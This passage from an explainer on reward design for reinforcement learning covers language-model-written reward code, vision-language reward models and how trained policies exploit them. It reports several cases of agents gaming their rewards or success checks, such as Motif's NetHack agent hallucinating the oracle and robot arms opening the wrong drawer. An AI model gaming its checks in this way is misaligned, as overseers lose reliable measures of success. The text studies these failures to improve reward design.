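The size of the model mattered more. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel using rewards from four versions of CLIP. The success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller versions and 100% with the largest, although the EPIC distance between the reward and human labels fell smoothly as the models got larger. Pan and colleagues had seen a similar jump in the opposite direction, with larger agents suddenly beginning to exploit a flawed reward.

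### Whole videos

A single frame can show that a robot is kneeling, but not whether a drawer is opening or closing. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores videos, using a model trained on short clips of people doing everyday tasks. At the end of each episode, the model embeds a video of what the robot did. The reward is the scalar product of this embedding and the task description's embedding, and all earlier steps earn 0. The description can be a sentence or a single video, which can even show a person or a cartoon hand doing the task.

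Before any training on the true reward, RoboCLIP's agents performed two to three times as well on simulated robot tasks as agents trained with GAIL or adversarial IRL. Each method had a single demonstration or description, which favours RoboCLIP because adversarial methods normally need more demonstrations. However, the other methods had access to exact object positions, and RoboCLIP's reward did not.

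The reward also reflected the style of a demonstration. In one video, the robot arm twirled its wrist as it opened a cabinet. The trained agent also twirled its wrist, but it missed the handle and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

On harder tasks, such as opening a tap, the agent sometimes approached the object and stopped there. Extra training on one full demonstration fixed this. The team also chose the best version of each policy by its true reward, which would not be available for a new task.

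When they replaced the video model with CLIP and scored only the last frame, the reward was useless. This need not contradict the humanoid results, since a pose is visible in one frame and even kneeling required the largest CLIP model. But it suggests that similarity rewards depend heavily on the match between task, model and camera. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes them as often noisy, inconsistent and sensitive to how the task is worded. Rocamonde and colleagues also list poor spatial reasoning among CLIP's weaknesses, which seriously limits its use for instructions such as "put the cup to the left of the plate".

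### Motif

Another option was to have a large language model compare pairs of outcomes and then fit a reward to its answers. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) did this for NetHack, a game in which a player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. The game prints short messages such as "The door opens." on 10% to 20% of screens, so a language model can judge events from the text alone.

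1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read pairs of messages from recorded games and chose the one that suggested better progress, or neither. It did this for 500,000 pairs.
2. A small network learned a reward for each message from these choices, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. An agent trained on this reward, either alone or together with the game's own reward.

Before the third step, the team set the lower half of the rewards to zero because the language model's judgments were noisy. They also divided each reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode, so a second appearance earned an eighth as much as the first. Without this division, the agent got stuck in loops of trying to use objects that its controls did not let it handle.

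An agent trained only on the learned reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself. Llama 2 preferred messages about opening doors and finding passages, which usually come before progress, so the agent got useful feedback much earlier. The agent also behaved more like a human player. Agents trained on the score killed their own pet in 99.4% of games, because this earns points, while agents trained on the learned reward did so in 33.4%.

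Adding a sentence to the prompt could change the agent's priorities. The agent killed 150% more monsters when the prompt favoured combat and collected 106% more gold when it favoured gold. The combat prompt also led the reward model to favour attacks on the pet.

### The hallucinated oracle

In NetHack's hardest standard task, the agent has to find a character called the oracle, who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. Motif's agent, trained on the learned reward combined with the game's reward, succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level.

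The agent had learned to stay alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold. While a character hallucinates, other creatures appear on screen as random monsters and people. The agent then stopped fighting and stayed near a creature until that creature happened to look like the oracle. The program that checks for success used only what appeared on the screen, so it marked the task complete.

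The false positive came from the hand-written success check, not from Llama 2's judgments. An agent trained only on the success check never found the trick because it did not survive long enough. The agent learned survival skills from the learned reward, and the success check then rewarded it for using them in the wrong way. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards that each produce reasonable behaviour can produce bad behaviour when added together.

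A slightly reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The team also changed the check so that success during a hallucination did not count. With the original prompt, the agent could still solve this version, though less often. The first success rate alone would have given a designer no reason to change the check.

### Comparing camera images

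A robot has no messages to compare, but by 2024 general vision-language models such as GPT-4V and Gemini could compare two images. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used them in place of the human judge in PEBBLE. While the agent practises, the method picks random pairs of images from its experience. The vision-language model first describes how well each image meets the goal. Based on that description, it then outputs 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better and −1 if it detects no difference. The method discards the pairs labelled −1 and trains the reward model on the rest, as in PEBBLE.

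Every task used the same prompt, with only the goal description changed. Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. A hand-written reward for folding cloth would have to track many points on the fabric, whereas an image shows the result directly. RL-VLM-F did substantially better than similarity rewards from three models, including CLIP and a text-only version of RoboCLIP, and than a reward model trained on scores between 0 and 1 from the vision-language model.

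Fitting a reward to many comparisons can average out mistakes. Suppose the vision-language model correctly picks the more open of two drawers 70% of the time. The reward that best fits its answers is $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$ higher for the more open drawer, so the agent still gets more reward for pulling the drawer open. Averaging does not help with mistakes that always go the same way, such as the human judges' error about the gripper in 2017.

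The method also requires that success be visible in an image, and each comparison used only a single frame for each side.

Researchers have since questioned both the use of comparisons and the need for a reward model. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) returns to absolute ratings of behaviour and reports that they use the model's feedback more efficiently than comparisons. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* keeps the comparisons but trains the policy on them directly, much as direct preference optimisation does for text.

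## Language models that write reward functions as code, from 2023

From 2023, researchers also had language models write the reward function as code. The model receives a description of the task and a list of the simulator's variables, which for the drawer would include the positions of the gripper and the handle. It returns a short program that computes the reward at every step, and training then runs without the language model. A person can read and edit each line of the program, which isn't possible when a vision-language model judges images, because that reward stays inside a network.

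### Templates and free-form programs

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, limited the language model to a fixed set of reward terms:

$$R(s,a)=-\sum_i w_i\,n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far a quantity, such as the height of the robot's body, is from a target $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns this gap into a penalty, and $w_i$ is its weight. GPT-4 first described the desired motion in words by filling in a template, then translated the description into weights and targets.

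A planner chose the robot's actions instead of reinforcement learning. It recomputed the best short sequence of actions at every step, so a user could watch the result and correct it at once. Four instructions were enough to teach a simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk. The system reliably solved 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 called ready-made movements. Without the description in words, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but left out the reward for moving the hand to the handle.

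In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 write any program as the reward function. The prompt contained a Python summary of the environment, some useful functions and, in some runs, an expert's reward for a similar task. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on GPT-4's rewards learned about as well as, or better than, policies trained on expert-written rewards. The Hopper's backflip, which took Christiano and colleagues about 900 comparisons, succeeded in all 100 trials without human feedback. Five other movements succeeded in 94% to 100% of trials, though the researchers judged the videos themselves.

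### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error by which most people design rewards. Their method needs a success measure $F$ that scores a trained policy. For opening a drawer, $F$ is 1 if the drawer is open by more than 0.39 metres and 0 otherwise. The search then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the part of the simulator's code that defines the state, and writes 16 reward programs.
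2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each program that runs without errors.
3. $F$ scores the policies, and the program with the best score goes back to GPT-4. With it go the values of $F$ and of every term in the reward at intervals during training.
4. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of that program, and the search returns to step 2.

A search lasts five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, which makes 400 programs.

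One of their examples is a simulated humanoid that should run as fast as possible. In simplified form, the best program of the second round was:

```
speed   = exp(forward_velocity / 1)
posture = exp(torso_height / 1)
reward  = speed + posture
```

GPT-4 then received ten snapshots of the training run, including these:

| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
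| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Success measure | −0.05 | 3.20 | 3.67 |

The prompt advises rescaling, rewriting or dropping a term that hardly changes, and rescaling one that is much larger than the rest. GPT-4 observed that the posture term had little effect and returned a new version:

```
speed   = exp(forward_velocity / 5)
posture = exp(torso_height / 10)
energy  = -exp(size_of_action / 5)
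reward  = speed + posture + energy
```

When the robot runs at 5 metres per second with its torso 1.2 metres up, sinking by 10 cm lowers the old program's reward as much as slowing by 2 millimetres per second. Under the new program, it lowers the reward as much as slowing by 2 centimetres per second. So posture counts about ten times as much as before relative to speed, though still very little. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Each score comes from a single training run, so part of the gain may be luck.

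### Comparison with human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks from two benchmarks, with ten kinds of robot. They state that it outperformed the benchmarks' expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks. Their detailed results show that this figure includes ties, since Eureka did as well or better on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in the other.

The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where training on $F$ alone scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1. The team limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that a few extreme results would not dominate the average. One generated reward for the drawer scored 12:

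$$r=\frac{1}{1+20d}+e^{-20(d_1+d_2)}+e^{20x},$$

where $d$ is the distance from gripper to handle, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from the two fingers to the handle, and $x$ is how far the drawer is open. The first two terms guide the gripper to the handle but never exceed 2 together. The third grows from 1 to about 2,440 as the drawer opens by 0.39 metres. This reward was negatively correlated with the human-written one, so GPT-4 had not simply reproduced the expert's solution.

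The comparison handicaps Eureka because the benchmarks' training settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards. It also favors Eureka because the search selected programs by the same $F$ used in the final comparison, while the human designers may have cared about things that $F$ does not measure, such as smooth movement.

Feedback between rounds improved the results. Two rounds of 16 programs did better than 32 programs written at once, and leaving the values of the individual reward terms out of the feedback lowered the average score by 28.6% on one benchmark. Scores also fell when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, so current language models would probably score higher than those tested in 2023.

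Eureka could also start from a human-written reward. In a task with a kettle and a bucket, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. In every task where the team tried this, the result beat both the human-written reward and Eureka's usual result. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. This fits the study by Booth and colleagues, in which most participants overlooked how rewards add up over time.

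The best-known result is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. Eureka first generated a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and the researchers trained a policy on it. They then trained that policy further, with the same reward, on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. The hand completed many spins in a row. A policy trained on the sequence from scratch with the same reward could not complete even one, so the result also depended on the order of training, which the researchers chose.

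### What people still have to supply

Someone still has to write $F$, but this is usually much easier than writing a dense reward, since for most of the 29 tasks it takes a single line of code. $F$ is also a proxy. In the kettle task, the hands are supposed to pour water into the bucket, but $F$ checks only that the spout is within 0.05 metres of the bucket, so a policy that never tips the kettle can count as a complete success.

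The search makes such errors matter more. Keeping the program with the highest $F$ out of 400 resembles best-of-$n$ sampling, with reward programs in place of answers. If a program produces behaviour that $F$ scores too highly, the search will tend to keep that program.

Selection by $F$ also does not ensure that a program does what its comments promise. In another example from *Eureka*, a hand turns an object to a target orientation, and GPT-4 added a "penalty for large angular velocities". For a speed $\omega$ above 5, the code subtracts

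$$e^{-10(\omega-5)}.$$

The penalty is almost 1 just above the threshold, 0.007 at a speed of 5.5 and almost zero at 6. It therefore shrinks as the object spins faster, which is the opposite of its stated purpose. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Such a bug can go unnoticed until a person reads the code, but a neural reward model cannot be checked this way.

Like many hand-written dense rewards, these programs need exact object positions from a simulator. After training, the robot no longer needs the reward, but its policy may still need the positions. When Xie and colleagues moved their policies to a real arm that picked up and stacked cubes, they had to estimate the cubes' positions using a depth camera and a network that outlines objects in images. For training on the real robot, a reward computed from images is often more practical.

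The search also takes a lot of computation. At 400 training runs per task, the 29 tasks required up to 11,600 runs. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, but only because the simulator trains policies up to a thousand times faster than usual. *DrS* (2024) states that Text2Reward assumes access to the task's source code and a pool of example rewards, although Xie and colleagues also tested it without the examples.

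### Feedback in words

If nobody can write a success measure, a person can watch the trained policy and describe what is wrong. Ma and colleagues tried this with the running humanoid, generating one program per round. The first program rewarded forward speed, and the robot moved in squat jumps. When asked for running, GPT-4 added terms for alternating the legs and staying upright, and the robot waddled like a duck with its torso low. The next version made it hop on one foot. While correcting the hopping, GPT-4 dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

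The final robot ran a little more slowly than the one from the automatic search, but a large majority of 20 students who compared the two on video preferred it. Its gait was safer and more stable, but the success measure counted only forward speed.

Xie and colleagues used the same kind of feedback to resolve an ambiguous instruction. A simulated four-legged robot told to lie down did so the wrong way up, and one sentence about its torso fixed this. In a cube-stacking task, feedback raised success from 0% to almost 100% when GPT-4 had started from an expert's example, but helped less without one. The person giving feedback saw only videos and learning curves, so in principle someone who can't program could do it, although the researchers did it themselves in these tests.

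A sentence can convey much more than the single bit in a comparison of two clips. It can name a cause, such as the low torso, which a reward model would have to infer from many comparisons. But the person has to wait for a whole training run to see whether the correction worked.

### DrEureka and the real robot

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used reward functions written by GPT-4 to train policies in simulation for real robots. In one task, a four-legged robot had to run forward at 2 metres per second. The original Eureka produced a policy that worked well in simulation by making the robot drag three feet and its hip along the ground. With the same policy, the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

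This is a documented case of reward hacking with a generated reward. The success measure depended only on forward speed, and the reward program had only general penalties for jerky actions and rotation, which did not rule out the dragging gait. Ma and colleagues explain that a robot can often score higher in simulation by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search favours reward programs without safety terms. Adding such terms afterwards can make the robot overcautious if the penalties are too large.

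They instead put safety instructions in the prompt, asking for a steady torso at a height of 0.34 metres, smooth leg movements and joints kept away from their limits. GPT-4 responded by multiplying the terms instead of adding them:

$$r=e^{-|v-2|}\cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|}\cdot e^{-5g}\cdot L\cdot e^{-0.1\,\Delta a}.$$

Here $v$ is forward speed, $h$ is torso height, $g$ measures tilt and $\Delta a$ is the change in action since the last step. $L$ is 0 if any joint is beyond its limit and 1 otherwise. At the right speed, a torso 10 cm too low reduces the reward by 39%, and a joint beyond its limit reduces it to zero, so the robot can't make up for bad posture with speed alone.

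| Reward and training | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated reward, no safety instructions | 1.83 | 0 |
| Generated reward, safety instructions | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| The same with varied physics, average of 16 settings | – | 1.66 |
| Human-designed reward and varied physics | – | 1.32 |

The "varied physics" in the table means that friction, motor strength, gravity and similar quantities changed at random during training, so that the policy would cope with a real robot that differs from the simulated one. A program first tested which values the first policy could handle, and GPT-4 then used the results to choose the ranges. When GPT-4 chose ranges without those results, 15 of 16 policies moved so jerkily that they were dangerous.

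A second task was to turn a cube in a robot hand. The best policy turned it 9.4 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the human-designed version. The average policy turned it 4.7 radians but was more likely to drop it. The team identified the best policy by testing all 16 on the real hand, which would be unsafe for some tasks. They also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward. It stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory and for more than four minutes outdoors.

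DrEureka moved some of the reward design into the prompt. Besides the torso height, the researchers specified how to scale a penalty on motor forces for the yoga-ball task. They also asked for a cube speed of only about 0.25 radians per second, because the simulator measured high speeds inaccurately. They still wrote the success measures by hand.

### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Several later systems still rely on a measure that people supply. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) judges its generated rewards by the benchmarks' fitness measures. *EvoNav* (2026), which writes rewards for robot navigation, gives the language model each candidate's results on several performance measures. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the language model writes a function that measures progress, but its prompt already contains code that defines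 success as having the object within 0.07 of its target.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduced LEARN-Opt, which receives only a written description of the robot and the objective, without the given measure or the source code. Language models write both the candidate rewards and the metrics that rank the trained policies. The results were comparable to Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so the search had to run several times to find a good one. Using a language model to write the metrics also introduces a new risk, because the same misreading of the objective may end up in both the reward and the metric, and the ranking would not reveal it.

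*SEES* (2026) uses GPT-5.6-Sol to write the success check, which serves directly as a sparse reward. An attempt counts as a success only if the check holds for three steps in a row. On 900 recorded attempts at 18 simulated household tasks, the generated checks scored between 95.9 and 98.2 on four measures of agreement with the official checks. These results are encouraging, but the attempts did not come from a policy trained on the generated checks. The tests of the feeding robot's reward model had the same limitation.

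The number of training runs remains a problem. Cardenoso and Caarls describe ORSO, which saves computation by concentrating training on the most promising candidates, though it still needs a predefined measure. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids reinforcement learning altogether. A language model revises the robot's policy as code after each trial, whereas Eureka would need thousands of training updates. This takes much less computation and time, but peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

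## Reward models trained on robot video and how policies exploit them, 2024–2026

Outside a simulator, a robot's reward often has to come from video. Similarity scores between images and instructions were often too noisy for this, and researchers began asking large vision-language models (VLMs) directly whether a robot had succeeded.

### Asking a general model

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters, on a simulated arm that moves a can. They cut three successful demonstrations into clips that all began at the start but ended at different moments, and asked the model whether the task was complete in each clip. It recognised every completed task but also judged 26.1% of the unfinished ones complete. Such models often report success as soon as the arm picks up the object.

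A policy can learn to produce these mistakes. On a task where the arm has to fit a nut onto a peg, the VLM's reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

Gumbsch and colleagues kept the model and changed the instruction. A second VLM reads a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the first model's wrong answers, then proposes a new wording. The new wording replaces the old one if it has a higher value of

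$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected}+0.01\times\text{share of finished clips accepted}.$$

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority, but it also means the search can settle on an instruction that rejects everything, which already scores 1 out of a possible 1.01. The team therefore repeated the search ten times and kept the best result. For the can, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, although the model now missed 31.2% of successes. Some of the improved instructions are inaccurate. One calls a blue stick red because that works better given the model's perception errors.

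When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the rewritten instruction did about as well as one trained on a hand-written success check, and its success rate was 20 points higher than with the original wording. But all the clips came from successful demonstrations, so the search never tested an instruction on failures such as a dropped lid or the wrong pot. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the wording could fail if the camera view or lighting changes.

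### Rewound video

Another option is to train a reward model on robot video. Most recorded robot data are successful demonstrations, because people collected them for imitation learning. Progress at frame $t$ of a $T$-frame demonstration is roughly $t/T$, so no one has to label it by hand.

In such data, however, progress rises in every video, so a network can do well by predicting that it always rises, without recognising failures such as a dropped cup. An agent that is still learning fails most of the time, and the network may give these failures high rewards.

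Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, made failures out of the successes by playing part of a video backwards. They cut a demonstration at a random frame $i$ and add the previous $k$ frames in reverse order. The targets then rise and fall:

$$\frac1T,\;\frac2T,\;\dots,\;\frac iT,\;\frac{i-1}T,\;\dots,\;\frac{i-k}T.$$

Suppose a 100-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup, and the gripper closes on it at frame 60. If the video plays to frame 60 and then rewinds 20 frames, the robot appears to reach the cup and then lose it. The network's target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. The network also trains on videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the target is always zero.

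To measure how much rewinding helps, Zhang and colleagues had the reward model rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new tasks. The rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. They found that the network could use frame counting as a shortcut, so they marked only the first frame's position. Marking every frame raised the correlation between predictions and time on successful demonstrations of new tasks from 0.79 to 0.85, but lowered the ranking score to 0.71. Testing only on successful videos would therefore have favoured the model that was worse at ranking attempts.

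In simulation, the reward model and a policy trained on 20 tasks with five demonstrations each, and the policy then practised eight new tasks. It succeeded 79% of the time with this reward model, about 40% with the best alternative reward model, and almost never with a success signal alone. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%.

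A person still had to signal each success and reset the scene. Practice also did not help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task. Rewinding can only produce failures that look like a success in reverse, so it cannot produce an example of a robot neatly picking up the wrong cup.

### RoboReward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) produced a wider range of failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Language models generate these instructions, and a VLM filters out those that do not fit the video. The team also cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points to create examples of partial progress.

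Each example has a score for the final state:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | Everything achieved |

Lee and colleagues chose this scale after an experiment in simulation. Policies trained on a learned progress score, whether continuous or in five steps, improved almost as fast as those trained on the true reward. A learned yes-or-no reward worked much worse.

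Most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. They added real successes and failures from RoboArena, where people had scored robots' attempts. They then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 examples and compared them with 20 other VLMs on 2,831 examples that people had checked. The table gives the average distance from the correct score for some of the 22 models.

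| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 |

RoboReward 8B beat GPT-5 mini only narrowly, even though it had trained on videos from the same sources as the test videos. A model with a low average error can also do much worse on some robots and scenes than on others. GPT-5's error, for example, was below 0.3 on one set of videos and almost 1.4 on another. These general models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

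Without the artificial failures, the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena's videos alone, the error hardly changed, presumably because the training data already included real failures from the same robot.

Lee and colleagues then used the rewards to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey placed on towel | Drawer opened |
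|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model produced the better policy. Lee and colleagues had found the same pattern in simulation, where the accuracy of several versions of a reward model on recorded attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of policies trained with those versions. They conclude that testing a reward model on recorded videos effectively predicts how useful it will be for training.

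### Robometer

Neither progress labels nor a five-point scale makes it easy to use a large collection of failed attempts. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and lifts it again, someone has to decide how much progress it had made at each frame. It is much easier to say that a successful demonstration is better than this attempt. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, therefore trained a VLM with 4 billion parameters on comparisons as well as progress:

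$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\mathcal L_{\text{succ}}.$$

The progress loss uses the $t/T$ labels on successful demonstrations. For the preference loss, the model receives two videos and predicts which one better follows the instruction. The success loss trains the model to predict whether the task is complete at each frame.

The preference output is computed from both videos together, whereas the Bradley-Terry model compares two separately computed scores. The reward is the progress output, which shares a network with the preference output. Each pair consists of a success and a failure at the same task, videos of two different tasks, or a demonstration and a rewound version of it. No person has to label the pairs. The training data contain more than a million recordings, including many failures, from 21 kinds of robot.

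Liang and colleagues tested each part by measuring how well the final rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

| Training | New simulated tasks | New real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Progress and preferences, with failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 |

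If there are no ties, 0.31 means 66% of pairs are in the right order and 0.64 means 82%. On successful videos from the new real scenes, all three versions tracked progress about equally well, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.95. As with ReWiND, the benefit appears only when the test includes failures. Generative Value Learning, a 2024 method that prompts a general VLM to estimate progress in shuffled frames, scored 0.19 on the real-scene ranking, and RoboReward's two versions scored 0.50 and 0.47.

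Liang and colleagues then trained a real robot, starting from an existing general-purpose policy. In at most 45 minutes of practice, Robometer raised the robot's success rate from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward 4B raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The reward models also determined when an attempt had succeeded. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

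### The same video in different words

All these reward models also take an instruction as input, and its wording can change the score. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot told to pick up a radish and then put it in a pink bowl. A reward model scored the same video 1 or 5 depending on whether the instruction began "Pick radish" or "After picking radish".

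The RoboRMBench benchmark has 2,390 videos and 21,673 paraphrases. Three language models checked the paraphrases for changes of meaning. A video counts as a crossing if the reward model gives it a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another. When the paraphrases switched between describing an action and describing its result, the crossing rate was 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30.0% for GPT-5.1 and 11.4% for RoboReward 8B. Replacing words with synonyms caused fewer crossings for most models. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably more stable.

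A training run normally uses one wording throughout, so the policy would not receive contradictory rewards, but the designer's choice of words could decide whether the run rewards success or failure. Jeung and colleagues also had models pick the best of 20 attempts. Three general models had almost the same average error, but the more stable ones picked better attempts, with average true scores of 3.22, 3.74 and 3.98 from least to most stable. Random choice would have given 3.16 and perfect choice 4.56.

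Averaging the scores over several paraphrases reduces crossings but requires more queries. Jeung and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL 4B with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases, and its crossing rate fell from 20.0% to 5.7%. Much of this improvement may come from training on labelled robot videos rather than from the penalty, since RoboReward 4B, which was trained from the same model without the penalty, had a rate of 8.6%.

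### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues showed that a policy can exploit a reward model while the policy's success rate rises. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 mm open. They counted an unsuccessful attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

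The researchers started with a policy learned from demonstrations and trained it further in ten runs. Five runs used Robometer's final success probability as the reward, and five used the true reward, which was how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers then ran three policies from each group on a real robot arm and cabinet, without further training.

| Further training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
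|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True reward | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer, success rose by 10.2 points in simulation, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points. The policies trained on the true reward had the same starting point and algorithm, so the difference must come from the reward. On the real robot, where each row summarises 120 trials, the gap in wrong-drawer failures was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

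RoboReward 8B had a similar effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. The reward scheme that Robometer's developers use for practice on real robots did too. Under that scheme, each step earns the predicted progress minus 1, and the episode ends when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. The agent therefore gains by finishing quickly, which avoids the endless episodes that GAIL's reward encouraged, but it gains just as much from a false success signal. In a related drawer experiment, the signal came on for 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of successes, and it came on earlier for the failures.

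### An accurate reward model with one bad error

Robometer would have passed an ordinary accuracy test on this task, even though it barely distinguishes successes from attempts that open the wrong drawer. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, is 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. When the only failures counted are wrong-drawer openings, the AUROC is 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

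The overall figure hides this because most failures are easy to recognise. Of the starting policy's 424 failures, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 mostly made little progress. Against those 352, the probability is 0.914. Weighting the two figures by their shares gives

$$0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914=0.850.$$

Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction for the recorded attempts. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. But when it named the top drawer, Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher than those that opened the top one. Its scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. This may be partly because Robometer's mismatched training pairs come from different tasks, which a network can often tell apart without identifying which of two similar objects the instruction refers to.

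Why do wrong-drawer openings become more common, if successes still score slightly higher? Under a KL penalty, the best policy re-weights each outcome by $e^{r/\beta}$, just as it does with a language model's answers. Here is an example with invented scores and $\beta=0.5$:

| Outcome | Share before | Score $r$ | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 28% |
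| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 21% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 51% |

The average score before training is about 0.32. Successful attempts and those that open the wrong drawer both score well above it, so training makes both more common and other failures rarer. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the success rate almost quadruples to 64%, but the robot opens the wrong drawer in 32% of attempts and fails in other ways in 5%.

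If wrong-drawer openings score higher than successes, strong optimisation eventually reduces success as well. This happened in another experiment, where the starting policy had already trained on learned rewards and further training could only change which of 24 fixed noise patterns steered the robot's motion. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, a drop that would at least have alerted the designer.

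These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that more accurate reward models lead to more successful policies. That finding relates accuracy to success rate, which also rose in Luo and colleagues' main drawer experiment. Lee and colleagues also compared versions of a reward model ranging from untrained to fully trained, and such large differences in overall accuracy may matter more than a single kind of error. But RoboReward 8B was the most accurate model in Lee and colleagues' test, and training with it still made the robot open the wrong drawer more often. Average error over recorded attempts is useful for choosing between reward models, but a low average doesn't rule out a harmful mistake on one kind of failure.

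### Predicting the exploit before training

Researchers can use the re-weighting formula to spot a possible problem before any training, because it requires only the starting policy's attempts and their scores. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of competing attempts.

For the drawers, these are all attempts. Luo and colleagues also tried a task with narrower competition, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so favoring one position would produce more stacks of whichever cube was there. Robometer scored stacks made from the second position higher, even when the cube was a decoy of nearly the same red.

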